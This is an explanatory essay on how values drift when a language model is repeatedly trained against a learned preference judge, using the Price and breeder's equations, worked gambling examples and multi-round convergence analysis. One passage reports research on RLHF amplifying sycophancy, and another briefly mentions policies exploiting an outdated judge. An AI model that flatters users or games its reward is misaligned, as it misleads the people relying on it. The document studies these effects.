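# Value drift when a model is repeatedly trained against a learned preference judge

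## The training loop and what value drift means in it

A large language model first learns to produce text by predicting the next word in a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it further to answer questions in ways people like, and much of this later training uses judgments of the model's own answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In newer versions, another language model compares the answers, and no person sees most of them.

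This kind of training can change the quality of a model's answers, but it can also change the model's political opinions or make it more cautious or more willing to take risks, without anyone having chosen that result. Value drift is the general name for such changes.

### One round of training

Researchers call the model under training the policy. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to each possible answer. The judge is the model that scores or compares those answers.

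Suppose a policy must choose between $50 for certain and a coin flip that pays $120 or nothing, and at the start it picks the coin flip half the time. *Value dynamics*, a project write-up on the forum LessWrong, describes a small training loop built around gambles like this. In each round, the policy writes a pool of six answers to each prompt. The judge compares each of the six with an alternative answer and keeps the two it prefers. The policy trains on the kept answers and is then tested on separate prompts, not used in training, to measure how often it now gambles. The next round starts from the updated policy, so the judge's earlier choices have already shaped the new pool.

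The judge can only choose among answers that the policy writes. If all six answers take the $50, even a judge that strongly prefers gambling cannot pick one that gambles. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build this kind of training data, makes the more general point that the way a pipeline generates candidate answers limits which behaviours training can reach.

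Whether each cycle continues from the previous cycle's model also matters. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism and then repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. One set-up had no real judge and always treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. In that set-up, the traits reliably grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous model, but most of the growth disappeared when each cycle started again from the original.

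### Reward models and prompted judges

One kind of judge is a reward model: a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward. To fit it, developers collect pairs of answers in which somebody has marked one as better. They then assume that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

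Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. The probability depends only on the gap between them. It is 50% with no gap, 73% with a gap of one point, and 88% with a gap of two. Fitting adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices people made, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). So if raters favoured the cautious answer in 73% of otherwise similar pairs, a well-fitted reward model scores caution about one point higher. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a higher average reward from a newly fitted model does not necessarily mean better answers.

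The other kind of judge is an ordinary language model with written instructions. Developers show it the question and one or two answers, and it returns a verdict. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt that instructs the judge to compare answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and to ignore their length and order. This method needs no new preference data, and developers can change the judge by editing the instructions. However, the judge's preferences come partly from its earlier training, and the instructions may not override them. Song's survey lists biases towards longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers from models of the judge's own family.

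Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while preference data from models have little noise but more bias. This difference seems important in a loop that runs many rounds, because noise can partly cancel between rounds but a consistent bias cannot. A bias that appears unrelated to gambling can still affect gambling choices. For example, a judge that scores confident prose higher will favour the coin flip if the answers that choose it happen to sound more confident.

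### Four ways to update the policy

Once the judge has spoken, the training code has to change the policy. Four methods are common.

The simplest method is to fine-tune the policy on the best-scoring answers, which Lambert calls rejection sampling. The policy learns from these answers just as it would from answers written by a person. The scores are not used after the selection, so an answer that was barely selected counts as much as one the judge scored far higher.

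Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen reference model. It needs no separate reward model because it puts the ratios between the trained model's probabilities and the reference model's directly into the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice, the probabilities of both answers can fall, with the rejected answer's falling further, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to behaviour that appeared in neither answer.

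Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) scores new answers with a reward model and compares each score with another model's prediction. It then makes text more likely if it scored higher than predicted and less likely if it scored lower. A clipping rule stops a piece of text from contributing to the update once its probability has moved more than a set fraction in the intended direction.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the predictor and instead compares several answers to the same prompt. It weights each answer's update by the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This division means that a group with rewards between 0.50 and 0.52 can change the policy as much as a group with rewards between 0 and 1, so a judge's weakest preferences may affect training as much as its strongest.

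Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over answers sampled from the policy, where p is the policy's probability for an answer and q is the reference policy's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. DPO has the same trade-off between reward and divergence built in.

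The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the earlier example, the policy starts out gambling 50% of the time. If the judge scores every gambling answer one point higher than every cautious one, the best policy with β = 1 gambles 73% of the time. With the same judge and β = 0.5, it gambles 88% of the time.

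The penalty applies in the same way to any change in the distribution, whether the change concerns gambling or punctuation. It also depends on the choice of reference. In their DPO runs, Roe and colleagues reset the reference at each cycle to the model that started the cycle, so the penalty limits how far the model moves in each cycle but not how far it moves over all of them.

### Does the judge change too?

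In the simplest arrangement, the judge stays fixed for the whole run. One of the comparison methods in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) works this way. While the policy trains, a frozen copy of the model it starts from, Qwen3.5-9B, grades each answer separately as correct or incorrect.

Alternatively, developers retrain the judge between rounds on new comparisons that include the current policy's answers. They do this because a policy trained hard against an outdated judge can find bad answers that score well (over-optimisation). But the new comparisons may also introduce new preferences. Roe and colleagues point out that companies refresh their preference data from user interactions, and that users' tastes may move towards what the model already does. People who have spent months with a bold assistant might come to rate boldness more highly.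 The next judge would then learn that preference and train the policy towards it.

In the last arrangement the policy judges itself, so every update to the policy also updates the judge. In the usual version, the policy is prompted to grade its own answers one by one, a method that *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* credits to Yuan and colleagues' 2024 work on self-rewarding language models. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version in which an answer's reward is just its log-probability under the current policy. In that version, a policy that already favours the coin flip gives it a higher reward, other things equal, and the next round strengthens that preference. With a prompted grader, the policy's preference is less closely tied to the reward, because a model can write bold answers and still grade them harshly.

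Self-judging is attractive because it takes few resources and seems to work. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, did nearly as well on four benchmarks with itself as judge as with much larger judges. Those benchmarks measure the quality of answers in areas such as medicine and science, so they do not show what happens to values. The label "self-improvement" does not show whether a system judges itself. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any loop that runs without continuing human supervision, including loops with outside reward models.

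### Measured value and value drift

The measured value is a number for how strongly the policy expresses a given value on a fixed set of prompts. In the gambling example, it is the share of answers that take the coin flip, which starts at 0.50. Value drift is any change in the measured value over training, whatever its cause and whether or not it is wanted. A policy that goes from 0.50 to 0.80 has drifted by +0.30.

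This use of the term follows Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*. They asked a model 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during training, drew five answers to each, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the issue. A model's value on a topic is the average of these probabilities for each stance, and the drift is the later average minus the earlier one. When they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training steps. That stage used no judge. Value drift can happen under any kind of training, including judged loops.

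Different questions can give a different number. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* compares the value preferences that five models show in short reactions with those they show in long answers, and finds only a weak correlation. The size of the stakes also matters. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to be cautious about small gambles and then tested it on astronomically large ones. The share of safe choices on the large gambles rose from 2% to about 70% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 52% after DPO. A measured value of 0.50 for coin flips over $120 therefore doesn't measure the policy's attitude to risk in general.

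It also matters when values are measured. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, followed the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through post-training and found that safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. Comparing only the first and last models would show the net change but miss both movements. They measured values with 43,960 queries, described in the post *Where do LLM values come from*, that each force a choice between two of 265 values. The result is a ranking, so a value can fall simply because others have risen.

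Any measured value has sampling error. A policy that gambles half the time on average will often produce 45 or 55 gambles in 100 answers. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified only if it rose by at least 15 points out of 100, to avoid counting noise in their scoring as a real change.

### Changes that can pass for value drift

A change in the judge is the easiest thing to confuse with value drift. If developers retrain a reward model and the new one scores gambling higher, the policy's average reward can jump even though the policy hasn't changed. Even a fixed judge can appear to change. In *Value dynamics*, a judge's preferences lined up with risk-taking more closely on some answers than on others, and training kept changing the answers. The measured value avoids this problem only if the prompts and the scoring method stay the same throughout.

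Loss of diversity is also distinct from value drift. A policy might at first gamble in about three of its six answers to every prompt, and later gamble in all six answers to half the prompts and in none for the other half. The measured value is 0.50 both times, so there has been no value drift, but the judge can no longer choose between gambling and caution within a pool. Value drift can also occur without a loss of diversity. In the DPO runs of Roe and colleagues, the variety of the models' outputs at first increased while the trait grew stronger, and it dropped in the runs where the text lost coherence.

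Changes in ability are harder to rule out, because choosing between gambles depends on arithmetic as well as attitude to risk. The coin flip for $120 is worth $60 on average, more than the certain $50, so a policy that gets better at working this out may gamble more without liking risk any more than before. To help separate the two explanations, the policy can also be offered a choice between the same $50 and a coin flip for $80, which is worth $40 on average. A growing taste for risk should make it gamble more often on both offers, while better arithmetic should make it gamble more often on the first and less often on the second. Skill and attitude to risk do vary separately in practice. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), most of the language models outperformed people on a betting task with known odds, yet they adjusted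 their bets less than people did as the odds improved.

A model can also score high on the measured value while its abilities collapse. One of Roe and colleagues' models reached nearly the top score for superstitious optimism with answers that were mostly lucky emojis. Bhatia and colleagues checked for this problem by running their models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found no decline.

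### The question about causes

Suppose all these checks come out clean, and the gambling policy finishes training at 0.88. We can't tell from this value alone how strongly the judge prefers the gamble. A judge that gives the gamble one extra point leads to 0.88 when β is 0.5, and so does a judge that gives it two extra points when β is 1. In the first case, a mild preference is combined with strong optimisation pressure, meaning that the update strongly favours high-scoring answers, whatever they contain. In the second, the preference is stronger and the pressure weaker.

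Chance may have played a part too. *Value dynamics* includes a set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The value rose in some of these runs and fell in others. Random drift is the part of value drift that differs between otherwise identical runs. Given a final value, how much of the change came from optimisation pressure, how much from the judge's preferences, and how much from chance?

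## Theory of one round: selection, transmission and chance

Animal breeders have long had a version of this problem. If the cows in a herd give more milk than their mothers did, the cause may be the choice of mothers, better feed or luck. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates the effect of choosing parents from everything else, and it applies to a pool of answers as well as to a herd. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, notes that Price soon extended it beyond genetics and that other researchers have used it in fields as distant as epidemiology and cosmology.

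### The Price equation for a judged round

In a pool of answers to one prompt, each answer has a value z, which is 1 if it chooses the coin flip and 0 if it chooses the certain $50. Each answer also has a weight w, which is how much it counts in training. If the loop keeps two answers and trains on them equally, those two have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0.

After training, the policy has a new measured value. Write z + Δz for the value that the updated policy takes over from a given answer, so that Δz is whatever changed on the way. The new mean value is the average of z + Δz, with each answer counted according to its weight:

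new mean = mean(w(z + Δz)) / mean(w)

Subtracting the old mean gives

change in mean = [mean(wz)/mean(w) − mean(z)] + mean(wΔz)/mean(w)

The covariance Cov(w, z) is mean(wz) − mean(w) × mean(z), so the part in square brackets equals the covariance divided by mean(w). With E as the usual symbol for an average over the pool, the result is the Price equation:

change in mean = Cov(w, z)/mean(w) + E(w Δz)/mean(w)

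*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the equation in the same way for organisms and their offspring. The derivation does not depend on how the judge works or how the policy learns.

Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission. When the loop keeps some answers and drops the rest, the selection term is the selection differential, which is the mean value of the kept answers minus that of the whole pool. The transmission term is the average difference between the kept answers and what the policy does after training on them.

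Assigning descendants to ancestors is less natural for language models than for cows. A calf has known parents, but a fine-tuned policy comes from all the kept answers at once, and no part of it descends from any single answer. The equation allows for this because, as Frank points out, the assignment can be entirely arbitrary. The simplest choice is to use the measured value of the whole updated policy as the descendant value for every answer. The transmission term is then that value minus the mean value of the kept answers.

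### Intensity, agreement and spread

A large covariance could come from a strict selection rule, a judge with strong preferences or a highly varied pool, and the covariance alone doesn't show which. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that his equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population.

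Breeders have an approximation that goes some way towards separating them. Plot the answers in a pool with the judge's score on one axis and the value on the other, and draw the straight line that best predicts value from score. Its slope is agreement × spread / (standard deviation of the scores), where agreement is the correlation between score and value, and spread is the standard deviation of the value. Selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the kept answers outscore the pool. Moving that far along the line raises the predicted value by

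selection differential ≈ selection intensity × agreement × spread

*Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives the same product for breeders who rank animals by an index, a combined score of several measurements. The index corresponds to the judge. If scores and values follow a joint normal distribution, the relationship between them is linear on average, and the product gives the expected differential exactly.

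Selection intensity measures optimisation pressure. If scores are normally distributed, it depends only on how many answers the loop draws and how many it keeps. The best of six draws lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the second best 0.64, so keeping two of six gives an intensity of about 0.95. The standard formula for large populations gives 1.09 for keeping one third, which is somewhat too high for a pool of six. When the loop keeps only the best answer, drawing sixteen instead of six raises the intensity from 1.27 to 1.77, an increase of 39% for 167% more generation.

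Spread measures how much the policy's answers vary. For a yes-or-no value, it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers in the pool that gamble. It is 0.5 when half of them gamble and 0 when all of them do. Spread must be measured within each pool because the judge only chooses between answers to the same prompt.

Agreement is the factor that reflects the judge's preference, but it also depends on the mix of answers being judged. Suppose a judge adds one point for gambling, and all other differences between answers give its scores a standard deviation of one point. If half the answers gamble, agreement is 0.45. If 95% gamble, agreement is 0.21, even though the judge's preference is the same, because there are few cautious answers left and gambling explains less of the variation in scores. Spread also falls, from 0.50 to 0.22, so the differential at a given intensity drops to about a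 fifth of its earlier value. A fall in agreement during training is therefore weak evidence that the judge has changed.

### A worked pool

Here is a pool of six answers from which the loop keeps the top two:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Value (1 = gambles) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

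The selection differential is 1 − 0.5 = 0.50, because both kept answers gamble and half the pool does. The Price equation gives the same number. Mean(wz) is 2/6 and mean(w) × mean(z) is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the covariance is 2/6 − 1/6 = 1/6. Dividing by the mean weight of 1/3 gives 0.50.

The scores average 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1.71. The kept answers average 5.5, which is two points higher, so the intensity is 2/1.71 = 1.17. Multiplying this by the agreement (0.68) and the spread (0.5) gives a breeder's product of 0.40, a fifth below the true figure.

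The shortfall comes from fitting a straight line. In this pool the line rises by 0.2 for each point of score, so it predicts values of 1.0 for answer A and 0.8 for answer B, an average of 0.9, when both actually have a value of 1. Answers C and D flatten the line because the judge preferred the cautious answer to the gambling one. But the loop dropped both, so that preference had no effect on training. If C and D swapped scores, agreement would rise to 0.88 and the product to 0.51, but the true differential would stay at 0.50, because agreement depends on the scores of all the answers and the swap wouldn't change which ones are kept.

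The product becomes exact for any pool if we replace agreement with the correlation between the value and the weights (0.71), and intensity with the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean (1.41). In this pool, where the spread is 0.5, it gives 0.50. However, the correlation with the weights depends on the loop's cut-off, so it describes the judge less cleanly.

The intensity of 1.17 is higher than the 0.95 given earlier for keeping two of six mainly because the two figures use different standard deviations. The 0.95 uses the standard deviation of the whole distribution the scores come from, while the 1.17 uses the standard deviation within the pool. Six draws usually vary less among themselves than the whole distribution does, so using the pool's standard deviation raises the intensity to about 1.10 on average for normal scores. The even spacing of the scores here raises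 it a little more. Anyone comparing intensities between two experiments has to check which standard deviation each one used.

### Reading off transmission

Suppose the loop trains the policy on answers like A and B, and the updated policy then gambles in 90% of its answers to new prompts. The measured value rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Selection contributes +0.50, and the transmission term is −0.10 because the updated policy gambles slightly less often than the answers it learned from.

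Transmission is often easier to use as a fraction. The policy moved 0.40 out of a possible 0.50, so transmission was 0.8. Breeders write this as R = S × h², where R is the response in the next generation, S is the selection differential and h² is heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on. Heritability lies between 0 and 1, but a policy can overshoot. For example, a few rounds of training on answers that gamble in 70% of cases might teach it that gambling is the right thing to do, so that it gambles in more than 70% of cases.

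The fraction also depends on the starting point. If the original policy already gambled on 60% of the new prompts, the change is only 0.3 and transmission is 0.6. Both measurements therefore need to use the same prompts.

Even then, the transmission term includes everything that isn't selection. Frank stresses this for organisms, giving lightning strikes and new food sources as examples. In a training loop, the term would include the effect of a learning rate that is too low, or any shift from training on the model's own text regardless of which answers the loop keeps. A control run can reveal that last effect. If a policy trained on randomly picked answers also moves from 0.5 to 0.6, then the judge's choices account for at most 0.3 of the 0.4.

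The transmission term can reverse the effect of selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) applies the Price equation to AI systems that write their own successors while people decide which ones receive computing power. If z is fitness itself, the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by its mean, so it can never be negative. Mean fitness can still fall, because successors may be less fit than the AIs that designed them. Similarly, a training loop that always keeps the highest-scoring answers can produce a policy with lower average scores.

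### Where chance comes in

The Price equation describes what happened in one round, including the effects of luck. A judge that picks two answers at random from the worked pool could pick any of 15 pairs, all equally likely. In three of them both answers gamble, and the differential is +0.50, as in the worked example. In three others neither gambles, and it is −0.50. So a judge with no preferences would produce the worked example's result one time in five.

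To remove this luck, Gardner replaces each individual's actual fitness with its expected fitness, averaged over all possible outcomes. Under the random judge, every answer has the same expected weight of 1/3, so the covariance and selection are both zero, and the whole +0.50 is chance. With a real judge, one could estimate the expected weights by running it many times on the same pool, but this addresses only luck in the judging. The six answers in the pool are also partly a matter of luck, since a policy that gambles half the time produces exactly three gambles in only 31% of pools.

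Much of this luck averages out over prompts. With the random judge, the differential in a pool like this one has a standard deviation of 0.32. The average over 100 such pools has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so luck in the selection would be very unlikely to produce an average differential of 0.2.

The training step adds its own randomness. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, gives an equation for a single update that separates this randomness from the systematic change in an answer's probability. The systematic part is proportional to the answer's current probability and to how strongly training favours it. There are two noise terms, one for the particular prompts that come up at that step and one for the particular batch. The systematic part also accounts for spillover, since training on one answer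 changes the probabilities of others. This spillover is one reason transmission is hard to work out from the kept answers alone.

### Values that the judge never considers

The covariance in the selection term doesn't depend on why the judge gave its scores, so a judge that scores confident prose highly can end up favouring the coin flip. Breeders call this indirect selection. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* uses the usual rule that the second trait's response equals the selected trait's response multiplied by the genetic correlation between the two traits, with both responses measured in standard deviations.

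For several traits at once, biologists use the Lande equation:

change in means = M f

M is a table of variances and covariances, which records how much each trait varies and which traits go together. The list f holds, for each trait, the slope of an answer's relative weight on that trait when the other traits stay the same. With gambling and confidence as the two traits, the first line of the equation is

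change in gambling = Var(gambling) × f(gambling) + Cov(gambling, confidence) × f(confidence)

Suppose that in a large set of answers, 50% gamble, 50% sound confident, and the two traits tend to occur together, with a covariance of 0.15. The judge favors confidence, with a slope of 1.2, and gives no weight to gambling. The share of answers that gamble still rises by 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18, from 50% to 68%.

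Now let the judge dislike gambling, with a slope of −0.4. The direct effect is 0.25 × (−0.4) = −0.10, and the indirect effect is still +0.18. Gambling rises by 0.08. It may seem strange that a judge can increase a behaviour it marks down, so here are the same numbers as counts:

| Type of answer | Before selection | Relative weight | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, gambles | 40 | 1.4 | 56 |
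| Confident, cautious | 10 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Hesitant, gambles | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Hesitant, cautious | 40 | 0.6 | 24 |

The judge gives cautious answers more weight than gambling ones, both among confident answers and among hesitant ones. But it also favors confidence, and most of the policy's confident answers are gambling ones, so the share of gambling answers rises from 50% to 58%.

Two correct measurements of this judge's preferences point in opposite directions, which matters when deciding whether the judge is to blame for drift. The overall agreement between its preferences and gambling is positive, which suggests that it favors gambling, but a test on pairs of answers that differ only in the choice of gamble suggests that it favors caution. Predicting drift in this pool requires the overall agreement, while the paired test is a better guide to what would happen if the policy learned to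 be cautious with confidence.

The estimated slopes can mislead if a relevant trait isn't measured. If gambling answers are also longer and nobody records length, the slope for gambling will partly reflect a preference for length. *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, which concerns social behaviour in animals, similarly shows that the regression coefficients in a generalised Price equation match the true effects if the regression has the right form and the population is very large. Trait Selection Decomposition, which applies this kind of accounting to reinforcement learning runs, has the same problem of choosing which traits to include.

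Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, is the best-studied case of such a value in language models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that under weak optimisation pressure, sycophancy rises if the reward model gives answers that agree a higher average score than answers that correct the user, and falls if the reverse is true. This holds whether the raters wanted agreement or just liked something that tends to come with it.

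### Updates that keep every answer

So far the loop has kept some answers and thrown others away. Most reinforcement learning does something smoother, but the selection term carries over. Recall that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and a smaller β means more pressure. Those multipliers are weights. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in any measured behaviour is exactly

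Cov(z, exp(r/β)) / mean(exp(r/β))

which is the selection term of the Price equation with w = exp(r/β). There is no transmission term, because their calculation lets the policy take on any distribution at all. For the earlier example with β = 1, the formula gives the same rise from 50% to 73%. They derive a similar covariance for picking the best of N answers, with a power of the answer's reward rank as the weight.

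Under weak pressure, their formula reduces to Cov(z, r)/β, which equals (standard deviation of reward / β) × agreement × spread. This has the same form as the breeder's equation, with the standard deviation of reward divided by β as the selection intensity. Their exact result for yes-or-no behaviours also contains the factor p(1 − p), so the rate of a behaviour hardly changes if the policy almost always or almost never shows it.

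Shapira and colleagues point out that stronger pressure can also reverse the direction of change when a few answers have extreme rewards. Suppose every cautious answer scores 1, while nine in ten gambling answers score 0 and the tenth scores 4. Gambling answers average only 0.4, so agreement is negative. With β = 4, gambling falls from 50% to 48%. With the same judge and starting policy but stronger pressure, β = 1, the rare high scores dominate and gambling rises to 70%. Agreement measured across the whole pool has the wrong sign for predicting this second result, which is a good reason to examine the top of the score distribution separately.

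Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes much further and argues that most learning algorithms share this structure. The law is

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

Here θ is the set of parameters that learning changes. The force f is usually the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, and the metric M scales the movement in each direction. The bias b covers changes that don't come from the current slope, such as momentum from earlier steps. The noise ξ has an average of zero.

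The derivation starts from the Price equation. Frank fits a regression of fitness on the parameters and puts it into the selection term, which turns the covariance into M f, the Lande equation. The second term of the Price equation becomes the bias, and Frank then adds the noise. In a breeding population, M is the table of variances and covariances, so a trait that doesn't vary can't respond however strong the force. In ordinary gradient descent, M is the step size. Newton's method sets M to the inverse of the performance surface's curvature, so it takes long steps where the surface is straight and short ones where it bends. The optimiser Adam combines its own rescaling with momentum.

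This is a reason to expect a force, a supply of variation and a noise term in judged training, even when the training loop looks nothing like a breeding programme. It is less useful for working out the size of a particular value drift. In a language model, θ usually means billions of numerical weights, and the share of answers in which the model gambles is a complicated function of all of them. The law can hold for every weight while transmission of the gambling value varies erratically from one round to the next. Frank also describes the law as a notational partition of change, which leaves it open to the oldest complaint about the Price equation.

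### Is it only bookkeeping?

Critics object that the Price equation explains no process because it is true of every process. The evolutionary theorist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that, to win, you must score one more goal than your opponent. *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (Felce, Liorsdóttir and Pachter, 2025) shows that the equation's continuous-time version is identical to the virial theorem, which describes moving bodies in physics, provided all the momenta are positive. Even Frank, who defends the equation, called it a mathematical tautology in 1995.

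The total change can be split exactly in more than one way. Frank gives another, equally exact split, in which the first term is the covariance between an answer's weight and the value of its *descendants*, and the second is the plain average of Δz. If every answer in the worked pool is credited with the updated policy's 0.9, the descendants all have the same value, so the covariance is zero and the entire +0.40 falls in the second term. For the same training run, the usual split gave +0.50 for selection and −0.10 for transmission.

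A similar problem affects any attempt to divide the drift between pressure and the judge, because the breeder's product multiplies them. Suppose one loop has an intensity of 0.95 and an agreement of 0.3, another has 1.27 and 0.6, and both have a spread of 0.5. The differentials are 0.14 and 0.38. The extra pressure accounts for 0.05 of the gap if the intensity is changed first, but 0.10 if the agreement is changed first. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, finds the same arithmetic in economists' studies of wage gaps and demographers' studies of mortality, and argues that such a split is purely descriptive without assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Anyone who claims that "a fifth of the drift came from pressure" therefore needs to state what was held fixed.

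Gardner replies that Cruyff's advice is very useful to a child who doesn't yet know the aim of football. On this view, the equation is meant to define selection, not to forecast anything. That seems a sound defence of the equation, but it would not satisfy a developer who wants to know where a model's values are heading.

*Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* argues that the equation can make predictions only when some of its quantities are calculated independently of the others. This is feasible in a judged loop because the pool and the scores exist before the training step begins. Suppose the policy gambles 80% of the time, and the new pools show an intensity of 0.95, an agreement of 0.3 and a spread of 0.4. The expected differential is 0.11. If transmission stays at the 0.8 measured in earlier rounds, the policy's gambling rate should rise by about 0.09, to 0.89. If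 the rate turns out to be 0.82, the forecast was wrong. Calculating transmission afterwards from the same round would have made the equation fit any result.

*Value dynamics* measures these quantities in small models, so its loops can supply such forecasts. Each forecast covers a single round. The updated policy writes different answers, and *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* notes that the covariances may then be different too. Forecasting further ahead requires either new measurements after every update or a theory of how agreement and spread change as the policy changes.

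## Theory of many rounds: where the loop settles

The simplest judged loop draws two answers to each prompt, keeps the one the judge prefers, and trains the policy until its new answers match the kept ones. Let p be the share of answers that gamble, and let q be the probability that the judge picks the gambling answer from a mixed pair. Both answers gamble in a fraction p² of the pairs, so the kept answer gambles too. Another 2p(1 − p) of the pairs are mixed, and there the kept answer gambles with probability q. The new share is p² + 2p(1 − p)q, which gives

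change in p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The factor p(1 − p) is the square of the spread. The factor 2q − 1 is the judge's preference, which ranges from −1 for a judge that always picks caution to +1 for one that always picks the gamble. The formula assumes perfect transmission and enough prompts for random variation to average out. It gives the new p from the old one, so we can apply it repeatedly.

### Same destination, different speeds

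Here is the share of gambling answers for two judges, starting from 10%:

| Round | Weak preference (q = 0.6) | Strong preference (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 19% | 65% |
| 8 | 33% | 99.7% |
| 12 | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 33 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The share passes one half in round 12 with the weak preference and in round 4 with the strong one, but both loops end with a policy that always gambles. The end point therefore shows the direction of the judge's preference, but only the speed shows its strength. A judge that picks the gamble six times in ten might look close to neutral in a test, and it would do limited harm over five rounds. Over forty rounds, it does about as much harm as a judge that picks the gamble nine times in ten.

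Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study the general version of this loop, with any number of candidates and any set of rewards. Their motivating example is image generators such as Midjourney, which offer a user four pictures and whose users' picks end up in datasets for later models. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to exp(reward), which for two candidates is the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to the answers with the highest reward, so answers that tie for the top keep their original proportions relative to one another. They also show that the average of exp(reward) rises in each round by at least a fixed multiple of its variance, so it stops rising only when all the surviving answers have the same reward.

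Drawing more candidates speeds this up, but noise in the judge limits how much. With q = 0.9, a rare behaviour's share grows by a factor of about 1.8 per round when the judge compares two candidates, and by a factor of at most 9 with any number of candidates. With q = 0.6, these factors are 1.2 and 1.5.

Where the loop settles does depend on the strength of the preference if the training data include answers from a fixed source. Suppose a fifth of the answers in every round come from a dataset in which 10% are gambles. The judge raises the share of gambles, the dataset lowers it, and the loop settles where the two effects balance, at 25% for the weak preference and 73% for the strong one.

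The results so far assume a fixed judge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets users' taste move a little in each round towards whatever the model now produces. Without outside data, every possible answer has its own end state, in which the model writes only that answer and users like it best. A model that starts close enough to one of these states settles there, provided no other answer has identical features. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. An early lead for gambling only gets the loop to its end state sooner when the judge is fixed, but it can decide the outcome when developers keep refitting the judge to such users. Mixing in enough reference data prevents lock-in, because the loop then reaches the same end state from any starting point.

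### Resetting the reference

Many loops also have a KL penalty. As explained earlier, the best policy for one round multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β). If the reference remains the original model, more rounds of the same optimisation achieve nothing, because the best policy is the same each time. If developers reset the reference to the latest policy before each round, the multipliers accumulate. After k rounds the policy is proportional to

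original reference × exp(kr/β)

which is what a single round would give with a penalty of β/k. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) calls β/k the effective temperature. The loop of Ferbach and colleagues has the same form when the number of candidates is very large, even though it contains no explicit penalty.

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose gambling starts with a 10% share, which is a log-odds of −2.2. If the judge scores gambling 0.5 higher than caution and β is 1, the first round adds 0.5 to the log-odds. With a fixed reference, the share rises to 15% and stays there. With resets, each round adds another 0.5, so the share reaches 45% after four rounds, 58% after five and 94% after ten.

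Over these ten rounds, the KL divergence between one round's policy and the next never exceeds about 0.03, but the final policy's divergence from the original is about 1.96. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor would see only small changes.

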